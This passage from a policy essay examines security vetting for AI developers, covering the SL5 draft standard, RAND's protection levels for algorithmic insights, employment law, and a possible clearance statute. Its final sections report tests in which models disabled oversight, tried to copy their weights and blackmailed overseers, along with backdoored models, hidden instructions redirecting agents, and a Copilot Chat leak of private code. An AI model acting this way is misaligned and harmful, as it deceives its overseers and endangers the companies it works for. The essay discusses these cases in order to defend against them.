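The ruling makes the Ding case weaker evidence of Chinese government espionage, but the case is just as useful for assessing company security. A disorganized thief copied files from Google, one of the world's most technically capable companies, for eleven months. A background check at hiring would probably have missed him, because he joined in 2019 and began copying three years later.

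Confidential information can also go to a domestic competitor. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models when he was about to leave for OpenAI.

### The SL5 Standard and its five levels

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues propose a private version of the clearance system in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft published in March 2026. They belong to a nonprofit task force at the Institute for Security and Technology. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. Security at that level could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states, even if the operation had the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants companies to be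 able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It also plans to produce a roadmap for getting there, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, as did Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it. OpenAI also appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in 2024.

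Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. The level depends on how much access the job gives to the most capable models and to the systems that protect them. The comparisons in the last column are approximate.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Duties | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
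|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks; periodic criminal checks and account audits; rescreening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring | None |
| SenL-2 | Criminal checks and account audits continue | As for SenL-1 | None |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs | L clearance |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval | Q clearance |
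| SenL-5 | Interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems; rescreening every 13 months | Follow custodian rules; accept restrictions after leaving | Q clearance with the Human Reliability Program |

Ding's undisclosed Chinese ventures would have broken the rules at SenL-3. The levels resemble the graded checks recommended in Just Security for foreign staff under technology control plans, but the levels also apply to citizens.

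Everyone, even at SenL-1, completes what Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. This covers more people than the nuclear system, which does not require the form from employees who never need Restricted Data. Rescreening is also far more frequent than the reinvestigation once required every five years for a Q clearance, and almost as frequent as the Human Reliability Program's annual certification. But the draft standard's personnel controls omit that program's medical and psychological reviews.

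Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Splitting a cryptographic key between them can enforce this. Suppose a company has 20 custodians, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights. If any of them could do it alone, the expected number of possible thieves would be 20 × 0.001, or 0.02. If theft requires two willing custodians, there are 190 possible pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance that both are willing, so the expected number of willing pairs is 0.00019, about a hundred times smaller.

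That calculation assumes that the two custodians decide independently and that an honest partner reads the request before approving it. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one custodian will try to recruit or deceive another, and a busy colleague may approve anything that looks routine. Even so, requiring two people to approve a request probably protects the weights better than a deeper background check on each of them.

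The draft's rules for buildings are harder to apply. Staff can reach its secure network, which would carry training, internal use of models and much of the company's research, only from shielded areas called Red Zones. Only SenL-5 staff may enter these areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Read literally, this means a researcher who runs experiments on the network needs either SenL-5, the highest level, or a SenL-5 escort all day. A company with 500 such researchers would have to raise most of them to a level meant for custodians of the weights, or employ many escorts.

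### What a government can check

Thiergart and colleagues describe their levels as the best approximation of government clearances that private companies can manage, and list whether this is good enough as an open question. There is good reason to doubt that it is, because a company can buy credit and court records and call an applicant's former manager, but it can't search FBI or CIA files. Files of that kind contained the decisive evidence against Klaus Fuchs and the clues that led to Ana Montes.

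Lying on the government's form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, whereas an applicant who lies on the private version will usually lose only the job. A company can also ask only private investigators and the applicant's own contacts about the applicant's years abroad. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, a problem that matters more for AI companies than for weapons laboratories.

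Under the draft, a company would also judge itself, because its own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its secure facilities. That person works for executives who lose money whenever a building fails certification or a new employee fails vetting. Government officials who decide on clearances do not need the applicant to finish a product, though they can be unfair, as Oppenheimer and El-Ganayni found.

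The task force suggests that companies might get government help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also call for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. They drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. These participants did not rate vetting among their ten most important priorities, a list that began with a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI.

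### Protecting ideas as well as files

The SL5 draft is most convincing about weights, which a company can keep on isolated machines controlled by a few custodians. Algorithmic insights, however, are in notebooks, code, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to these insights.

The RAND team consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts rated how feasible each method of theft would be for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a billion-dollar state operation. They also rated how well each set of defenses would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted its recommendations where defenses were too weak or needlessly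 strong.

The resulting list has 44 methods of attack. Thirty-eight came from the report on weights, and six are new:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current employees in conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks what it knows

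Most of the additions exist because a valuable idea, unlike a model's weights, can be short enough to pass on in casual conversation. Workshop participants thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the basic design behind today's language models, could leak this way. The experts considered spying through people the most serious threat. They judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

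Each of RAND's five insight security levels is meant to stop a corresponding class of attacker. The first two consist mainly of ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and collecting them from departing employees. Level 3, meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, adds screening of new staff, random checks of desks and devices, and software that learns each person's normal behavior and flags deviations from it. That software has the same base-rate problem as the polygraph.

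Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle. At level 2, managers avoid sharing sensitive research with teams that don't need it. At level 3, each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. Level 4 gives each compartment separate encryption keys, and the operating system stops even an administrator in one compartment from reading files in another. At level 5, nobody in the most sensitive compartments may work in two at once.

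Some AI companies have started their own vetting. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff developing the o1 model had to check that colleagues belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices.

One recruit in the right compartment may give a foreign service what it wants, because secrets are rarely of equal value, even if collecting everything from a company with ten compartments would take ten recruits. The people who combine the work also need to see what is in different compartments, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos. RAND acknowledges that its ban on belonging to two compartments is particularly hard to apply to AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas.

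AI tools can also bypass a company's internal access controls. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can suggest a restricted technique to an engineer who has no permission to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code from private repositories. A company that compartmentalizes information among its staff therefore has to limit what its AI systems can access and share too.

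### Research at levels 4 and 5

At level 4, which aims to stop ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, a researcher would leave her phone and watch outside the secure area and pass a biometric check. She could not use a coding assistant that sends data to an outside company. She would need a second person present for the most sensitive material. Some documents would contain small deliberate alterations, different for each reader or group, so that a leaked copy could be traced to that reader or group. Guards could search her bag on the way out.

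The rules would also apply outside work. She would need approval for foreign travel, and the company would review papers and online posts that touched on sensitive work. She would have to report relationships that might expose her to pressure. If she held a highly privileged post, she would have to take regular holidays so that a substitute could notice anything irregular. She could work away from her usual office only at approved fixed sites.

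Level 5 closely resembles wartime Los Alamos. Researchers could discuss the protected ideas only in approved facilities built to the standards for the most sensitive intelligence, and they might have to live on site. They would need government clearances or equivalent vetting. Construction, accreditation and clearances can take years, so RAND advises companies that may need this protection to start planning early. The SL5 task force gives similar advice but hopes to rely more on private vetting.

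The experts agreed on the lower levels, on compartments and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical defenses. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most from intelligence backgrounds thought them essential for defending against a state. They also disagreed about whether the strictest measures justified the lost productivity, though neither side denied the losses would be large.

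The study cannot settle that second dispute. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research and only one in AI safety, while four were security engineers and four led security organizations. They were well placed to judge how someone might steal an idea, but less so to judge how many ideas a divided laboratory would miss. Nobody measured that loss, so Aschenbrenner's hope of keeping 90 percent of research speed remains untested. RAND leaves each company to decide which insights deserve protection, and suggests that a company might reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. That is a sensible place to begin because strict rules for the weights burden few people.

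### What employment law allows

A company that wants to imitate the Q clearance must follow employment law written for ordinary jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, is especially restrictive. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life, as a company might for the reference interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5. The employer must give a separate written notice, obtain written consent and offer the employee a copy of the report. The outside firm generally can't report convictions more than seven years old or arrests that did not lead to conviction. A person can sue an employer that violates their rights under the act for $10,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater.

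Lawyers commonly advise employers to obtain fresh consent for each new report, which is awkward for continuous monitoring. A company can avoid some of these rules by conducting interviews itself, though it must still share most public records it collects. The Act also relaxes its limits on old records if a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to check them. A federal vetting rule could therefore let companies obtain information that they cannot get for their own programs.

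Thiergart and colleagues list employee monitoring in California and Illinois as an unsolved problem. California's privacy law lets employees ask what personal data their employer holds about them, which could expose parts of a monitoring file. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue companies that don't. A company using the biometric doors in RAND's level 4 would need this consent from everyone who used them in Illinois.

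Other state laws would weaken particular parts of the plan:

- California voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so the restrictions on departing SenL-5 staff could protect secrets but could not keep people from working for a rival.
- California also protects most employees who use cannabis off duty. It exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance, so the same researcher could lose a Q clearance over marijuana but keep her post under a private system.

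Federal law also limits how companies can vet employees. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from polygraph screening, but they lose little because it is bad at finding spies. Disability law allows medical examinations of current employees only for job-related reasons, so a company would have to justify anything like the Human Reliability Program's annual reviews. Immigration law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over refugees and many permanent residents unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it, so an AI company could not adopt the Q clearance's citizenship rule on its own.

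These laws protect employees from intrusive checks but do little for those a company decides are a risk. Most American employers can dismiss staff without a hearing. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said that a memo he had sent the board about poor security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. A Q clearance holder accused of the same thing would ordinarily receive written charges and could answer them before an administrative judge. A company that adopts government-style vetting should offer similar rights by contract, because security rules otherwise give managers an easy way to remove critics.

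### Federal help for willing companies

On June 5, 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defenses together and "assisting with personnel vetting". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* stresses that the arrangement is voluntary.

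The offer addresses the main weakness of private vetting. An agency could check a company's proposed custodians against its files and warn the company about any of them, without giving anybody a clearance. But the memorandum doesn't specify what officials may search or disclose. It also creates no enforceable rights, so an employee who lost a post because of a mistaken warning couldn't use it to demand the evidence or a hearing. If officials gave only a yes or no, the company might not know the reason either.

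The memorandum also orders work on a reserve of AI experts outside government who could help agencies with national security problems. Members who worked on classified problems would need clearances, so their employers would gain a few people whom the government had investigated. These people could fill custodian posts, but the reserve would not cover most researchers.

The memorandum does not require agencies to publish their partnerships, so a company could receive help with vetting without its staff or the public knowing. The government's public actions since then have been less cooperative. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Lutnick cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's models without assessing them individually. By December the NSA, one of the agencies told to help willing companies, was considering mandatory clearances for cryptography research.

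## What a clearance law for AI researchers would need

The federal government helps with vetting only at companies that want it, and nobody has identified a law that would let the NSA require clearances at the others. Congress could pass such a law, but it would have to define what the law protects before deciding whom to vet, because that definition determines how many people need a clearance. The Atomic Energy Act defines nuclear secrets using only three subjects, and there is no similarly short list for AI.

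### What would be secret

Congress would copy the Atomic Energy Act most closely by restricting all data on training AI models whose abilities exceed a set threshold. It could instead list specific techniques, such as ways of training one model across many small, scattered sites. Or it could restrict only particular findings that a senior official had judged dangerous, which is roughly how the Department of Energy now treats nuclear information from private inventors.

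None of these laws would have covered the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* notes that the transformer researchers, most of them at Google, trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight chips. Those models were too small to meet any threshold aimed at dangerous systems, and a list could not have named a design that did not yet exist. The researchers worked mainly on translation, so an official looking for dangerous findings would have seen a better translation program. Under the capability threshold, the design would have become secret once companies began training far more capable models with transformers, because it would then have counted as data about training them. By that time it was already in textbooks, so Congress would have to exempt anything that researchers had already lawfully published.

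If the threshold were set at the level of the best open models of 2024, it would restrict all of DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model, but DeepSeek is in China and anyone can download the report. The restriction would fall mainly on Americans with clearances, who could not freely discuss a document that their competitors were reading. A list of restricted techniques would cover parts of the report. But DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3, so a list drawn from the report would mostly name ideas from other people's public papers. The rule on dangerous findings would not restrict the report, which is sensible because the report is already public and could not be made secret.

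Suppose four people at a startup discover a training method that halves the computing power a model needs, but have tested it only on small models. The capability threshold would probably not cover it, yet the same method would be secret at a large company that used it on a flagship model. A list would not cover the method until officials heard of it and added it. Rivals could then use a public list to see where to look, but if officials kept the list secret, researchers could not know what was forbidden. The rule on dangerous findings would work only if the startup reported the method and an official understood its importance.

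| Definition | Transformer paper, 2017 | DeepSeek-V3 report, 2024 | Unpublished training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data on training models above a capability threshold | Missed at first, restricted once it was common knowledge | Caught, too late to matter | Caught at a large company, probably missed at a startup |
| A list of named techniques | Missed | Partly caught, too late to matter | Missed until officials learn of it |
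| Findings that an official judges dangerous | Missed | Left alone | Caught if someone reports it and an official sees why it matters |

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines the first two approaches and cites Restricted Data as a precedent. It would restrict research on decentralized training methods, better AI chips, and training improvements that significantly advance general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing power required. Research on specific applications would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. The transformer paper would probably have qualified for that exemption, because nobody knew in 2017 what else the design could do.

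The treaty lets an international office redraw these boundaries as the technology changes. That flexibility is necessary in AI, but researchers would lack the protection Senator McMahon claimed for the 1946 Act, which was that officials could remove information from the secret category but never add to it. A researcher could therefore start a project legally and find it prohibited before finishing.

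A narrow rule on dangerous findings is the most workable of these definitions, but it depends heavily on honest reporting. Model weights are much easier to define because they are a particular file, and a company can say who can copy it. Congress could therefore require vetting for access to the weights without classifying any ideas.

### How many people would need clearing

The law might cover only people who can copy model weights or alter the systems that guard them. If five leading companies each have 100 such people, it would apply to 500. A law covering all technical staff at the top AI companies would apply to about 5,000 people, based on a 2025 estimate in MIRI's draft treaty that is probably now too low. The draft also estimates that 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If 20,000 of them work at American universities, a law covering both companies and universities would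 apply to about 25,000 people.

The fees below range from the $5,890 that federal agencies pay for the investigation a Q clearance requires to the roughly $11,200 that private companies pay through the NRC. The table assumes a wait of 243 days, which is how long defense contractors' staff recently waited for an initial Top Secret clearance. It also assumes that a company researcher costs $400,000 a year, that a university researcher, often a student, costs $80,000, and that neither does any useful work while waiting. The last column applies the government's current rate of 1.13 alerts per quarter for every 100 people under continuous vetting.

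| Who needs a clearance | People | Investigation fees | Pay while waiting | Alerts per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with access to weights | 500 | $3–6 million | $130 million | 6 |
| All technical staff at leading companies | 5,000 | $29–56 million | $1.3 billion | 57 |
| University researchers as well | 25,000 | $147–280 million | $2.4 billion | 280 |

The fees are trivial for companies of this size. The wait costs far more, even if people find other work to do and the true figure is therefore a quarter of the one shown. Congress could avoid most of that cost by letting current staff keep their access during the investigation, as it did for Manhattan Project workers in 1946. But the law would then not protect against existing staff for the first eight months.

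These figures are also based on everyone being eligible. If 40 percent of the 5,000 company staff are foreign citizens, which is a guess, 2,000 people could not apply under the nuclear rules. Losing them would cost the companies more than everything in the table. Investigators could easily handle the smallest group, but 25,000 new cases would add about 16 percent to the 152,000 that DCSA had pending in spring 2026.

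LawAI, a legal research institute, studied the related problem of bringing outside AI experts into government within days of a crisis. It found that Top Secret clearances with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year, and that the rules on past drug use may especially deter candidates from Silicon Valley. Its proposed remedies include hiring more investigators, accepting other agencies' clearances more widely, counting past drug use over a shorter period, and granting more interim clearances. The first three would save time at little risk. Interim clearances are riskier because they let people start work before their investigation is complete, as Klaus Fuchs did in 1941.

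### Statute, contract or consent

The bills and proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly rely on advice, money and cooperation. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with clearances, described a provision of the 2025 intelligence authorization bill that called for an "AI Security Playbook". The provision covered the protection of model weights, insider threats, clearance decisions and counterintelligence, and required the Director of National Intelligence to consult AI developers and researchers. Congress passed an intelligence authorization that December as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Such a playbook could only advise companies to vet their engineers and would give officials no power to reject any of them.

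The government has more influence over organizations that depend on its money. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill in July that would deny intelligence funding to the national laboratories unless they kept out all visitors from countries of concern such as China, Russia and Iran. A similar condition could require clearances at any AI company that sells to the government, or in any university department that takes federal grants. The fellowship dispute of 1949 showed that Congress can impose vetting on open research this way if researchers need the money badly enough.

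President Trump's June 2026 memorandum relied on cooperation, telling the FBI and the intelligence director's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). Six weeks later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Companies that need the government's goodwill to release their next models will often agree to such cooperation.

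The government could bind a professor through the conditions of a federal grant, though for unclassified work it would first have to change or override President Reagan's directive on fundamental research. A professor with private money, or a startup with its own investors and no federal customers, could ignore both contracts and voluntary agreements, so only a statute would bind them. That statute might have to go as far as MIRI's draft treaty, which would forbid people to fund, supervise, publish or even teach prohibited research. A law against teaching an idea would face the First Amendment objections that the courts never resolved in the Progressive case.

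Congress could defend a clearance law in court much more easily if the law regulated access to files. A statute could require any organization that holds the weights of a model above a set capability to vet the people who can copy them. The startup would be covered from the day it trained such a model, whoever paid for it. The professor would be covered only if the university held such a model, and could otherwise write and teach freely.

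In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo makes the economic case for government involvement. A company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not. A rule that bound every company would remove that disadvantage. Nevo wants federal agencies to design the screening and suggests that it may require exceptions to employment law, citing nuclear regulation as a precedent.

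The NRC's rules for power plants are a closer model than the Q clearance. Plant operators must screen workers before letting them into protected areas without an escort, and the screening includes an FBI criminal records check. The operator decides who gets access under federal standards, and most of these workers never see classified information. An AI version would let companies check government records that they can't access now, and it could admit foreign citizens.

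### Outside scrutiny and appeals

Secrecy makes a company harder to check from outside. Barnett could count the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 only because DeepSeek had described them. He had to leave out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which he names as a limitation of his study. Under a law that restricted all data on advanced training, nobody without a clearance could do such research on any new American model. A rule that covered only dangerous findings would leave most safety research open, but it would restrict research that shows in detail how a safeguard fails.

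Auditors could still work inside the companies. Scher points to the NRC, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He also suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. The company's secrets would stay in the building. But inspectors would need to be sure that they had been given all the code and that nobody had tricked the system reading it. They would also need clearances, and no agency whose performance they were judging should be able to withdraw those clearances.

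Companies could publish some information about vetting without revealing secrets. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends summarizing the background checks for high-risk jobs and recording any breaches of security rules. It treats a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety if the vetting is thorough. That condition matters because a company that monitors its staff badly will also flag few of them.

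Whistleblowers have a harder problem, since the evidence that a model is dangerous may be secret. An employee who gave it to a newspaper could go to prison. The law would have to name people outside the company who could lawfully receive it, such as an inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress. Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

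The employee would also need a lawyer who could see the evidence. Oppenheimer's lawyer never got a clearance, and President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. A statute could guarantee a cleared lawyer to every employee who files a complaint and stop officials from withdrawing the lawyer's clearance during the case. Scher himself warns that governments could use controls on AI research for political repression.

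Officials can also keep the system of control itself secret. VandeHei found it unclear why the administration conceals how heavily it regulates unreleased models. A statute should at least require officials to publish how many people they refuse clearance, how long cases take and how many findings they restrict.

A researcher might appeal either the refusal of a clearance or the decision to restrict a finding. In *Egan* the Supreme Court left Congress free to provide for outside review of refusals. Congress could send both kinds of appeal to federal judges, who already handle classified evidence in criminal trials. Those judges could examine the reasons for a refusal, which no court would do for Abdel El-Ganayni. For disputed findings, they would need technical advisers who work for neither the agency nor a rival company. Even a correct decision may come too late for someone's career if it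 takes eight months, so the law should continue the person's pay during an appeal. The Human Reliability Program similarly does not treat temporary removal as a reason to cut pay.

### AI systems as insiders

Every insider was a person in 1946, but AI systems now write code and run experiments at the companies that build them, often with access to the same files as the staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also put AI models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil service has passed 1.3 million users. Most federal rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover an AI system that leaks or sabotages something.

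In laboratory tests, models have disabled oversight, tried to copy their own weights and blackmailed the people in charge of them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers designed these tests to provoke bad behavior and that models may not behave this way in ordinary use.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares human and AI insiders in detail. Most known human insiders turned against their organization after they joined it, and something similar can happen with a model. Researchers have trained models to behave well until a certain date and then act maliciously, and further safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A foreign intelligence service must find a person's debts or grievances before it can exploit them, but it may be able to redirect an AI agent by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads.

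Much of a clearance investigation, such as interviewing neighbors and checking finances, has no equivalent for a model. But a company can put a model through thousands of staged temptations, which it could never do with an employee. Pistillo and colleagues recommend such tests before a model gets access, followed by continuous monitoring and controls that limit the damage if both fail. They also want agencies to decide in advance what behavior would make a model lose access. One weakness of the tests, which Scher notes, is that models are getting better at recognizing them.

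The two-person rule also works less well for AI agents, because it depends on two parties deciding independently. Two copies of the same model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that both approve a theft could be almost as high as the chance that one does. A company should pair an AI agent with a person, or at least with a very different model.

AI research agents also make it harder to define a secret. If an agent discovers a dangerous training method overnight, employees may not notice, and in that case a law that relies on people to report their findings would fail. Companies would have to screen what their agents write, as many already screen customers' requests for help with weapons. Scher points out that closely monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. A government could therefore be much stricter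 in monitoring AI agents than it was with nuclear scientists.

### Small projects, and whether partial control buys time

An AI researcher who leaves with a training method may need much less to use it than a scientist who left the Manhattan Project with the bomb design, who still needed plutonium. MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. At the draft's optimistic estimate of their speed, they could perform 10²² operations, the treaty's threshold for monitoring a training run, in 7.3 days. Barnett estimates that all the training for the transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 16 chips would finish in about 42 minutes at the same speed.

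Governments can easily find data centers with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. The draft treaty says it is unclear whether they could detect 1,000 chips, and that detection would likely be quite difficult below 100. A small group could therefore work undetected in the United States, or move to a country without a clearance law. It could also split its work between countries. The treaty gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. An American statute could punish the company if it was American, but might not apply to anyone else involved.

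Stopping researchers from leaving would repeat the mistake the United States made with Qian Xuesen. There is a better precedent for paying them to stay. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. AI researchers would cost far more to retain, but a government that ended someone's career by refusing a clearance would have a strong reason to offer something in return.

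Supporters of partial control reply that a law can work without catching everyone, because most researchers want legal, well-paid jobs and investors avoid projects that could send them to prison. Scher guesses that an international ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. At 5 percent, a year's worth of progress would take 20 years if progress is proportional to effort. If extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so that progress is proportional to the square root of effort, it would take about four and a half years. AI agents could shorten either period by replacing the missing researchers.

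Hidden groups would also struggle to test their ideas at scale. Barnett found that the hardware used to develop new techniques had more than doubled each year, and that the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued. Projects of that size are easier to find than a few machines in an office. If governments also reviewed the code on large, monitored clusters, as Scher proposes, a group could not easily use its secret method there. But Barnett's figures cover only successful, published work, and he expects researchers short of computing power to look for methods that need less of it.

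These estimates are for a ban on research. A clearance law would gain less time because it lets approved researchers continue, though it can delay the spread of their results. Scher thinks that if companies kept their methods secret, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the leaders. A delay of a few months would do little to stop a rival from eventually building the same system, but it could be valuable if the government had a specific task to finish in that time, such as replacing weak encryption.
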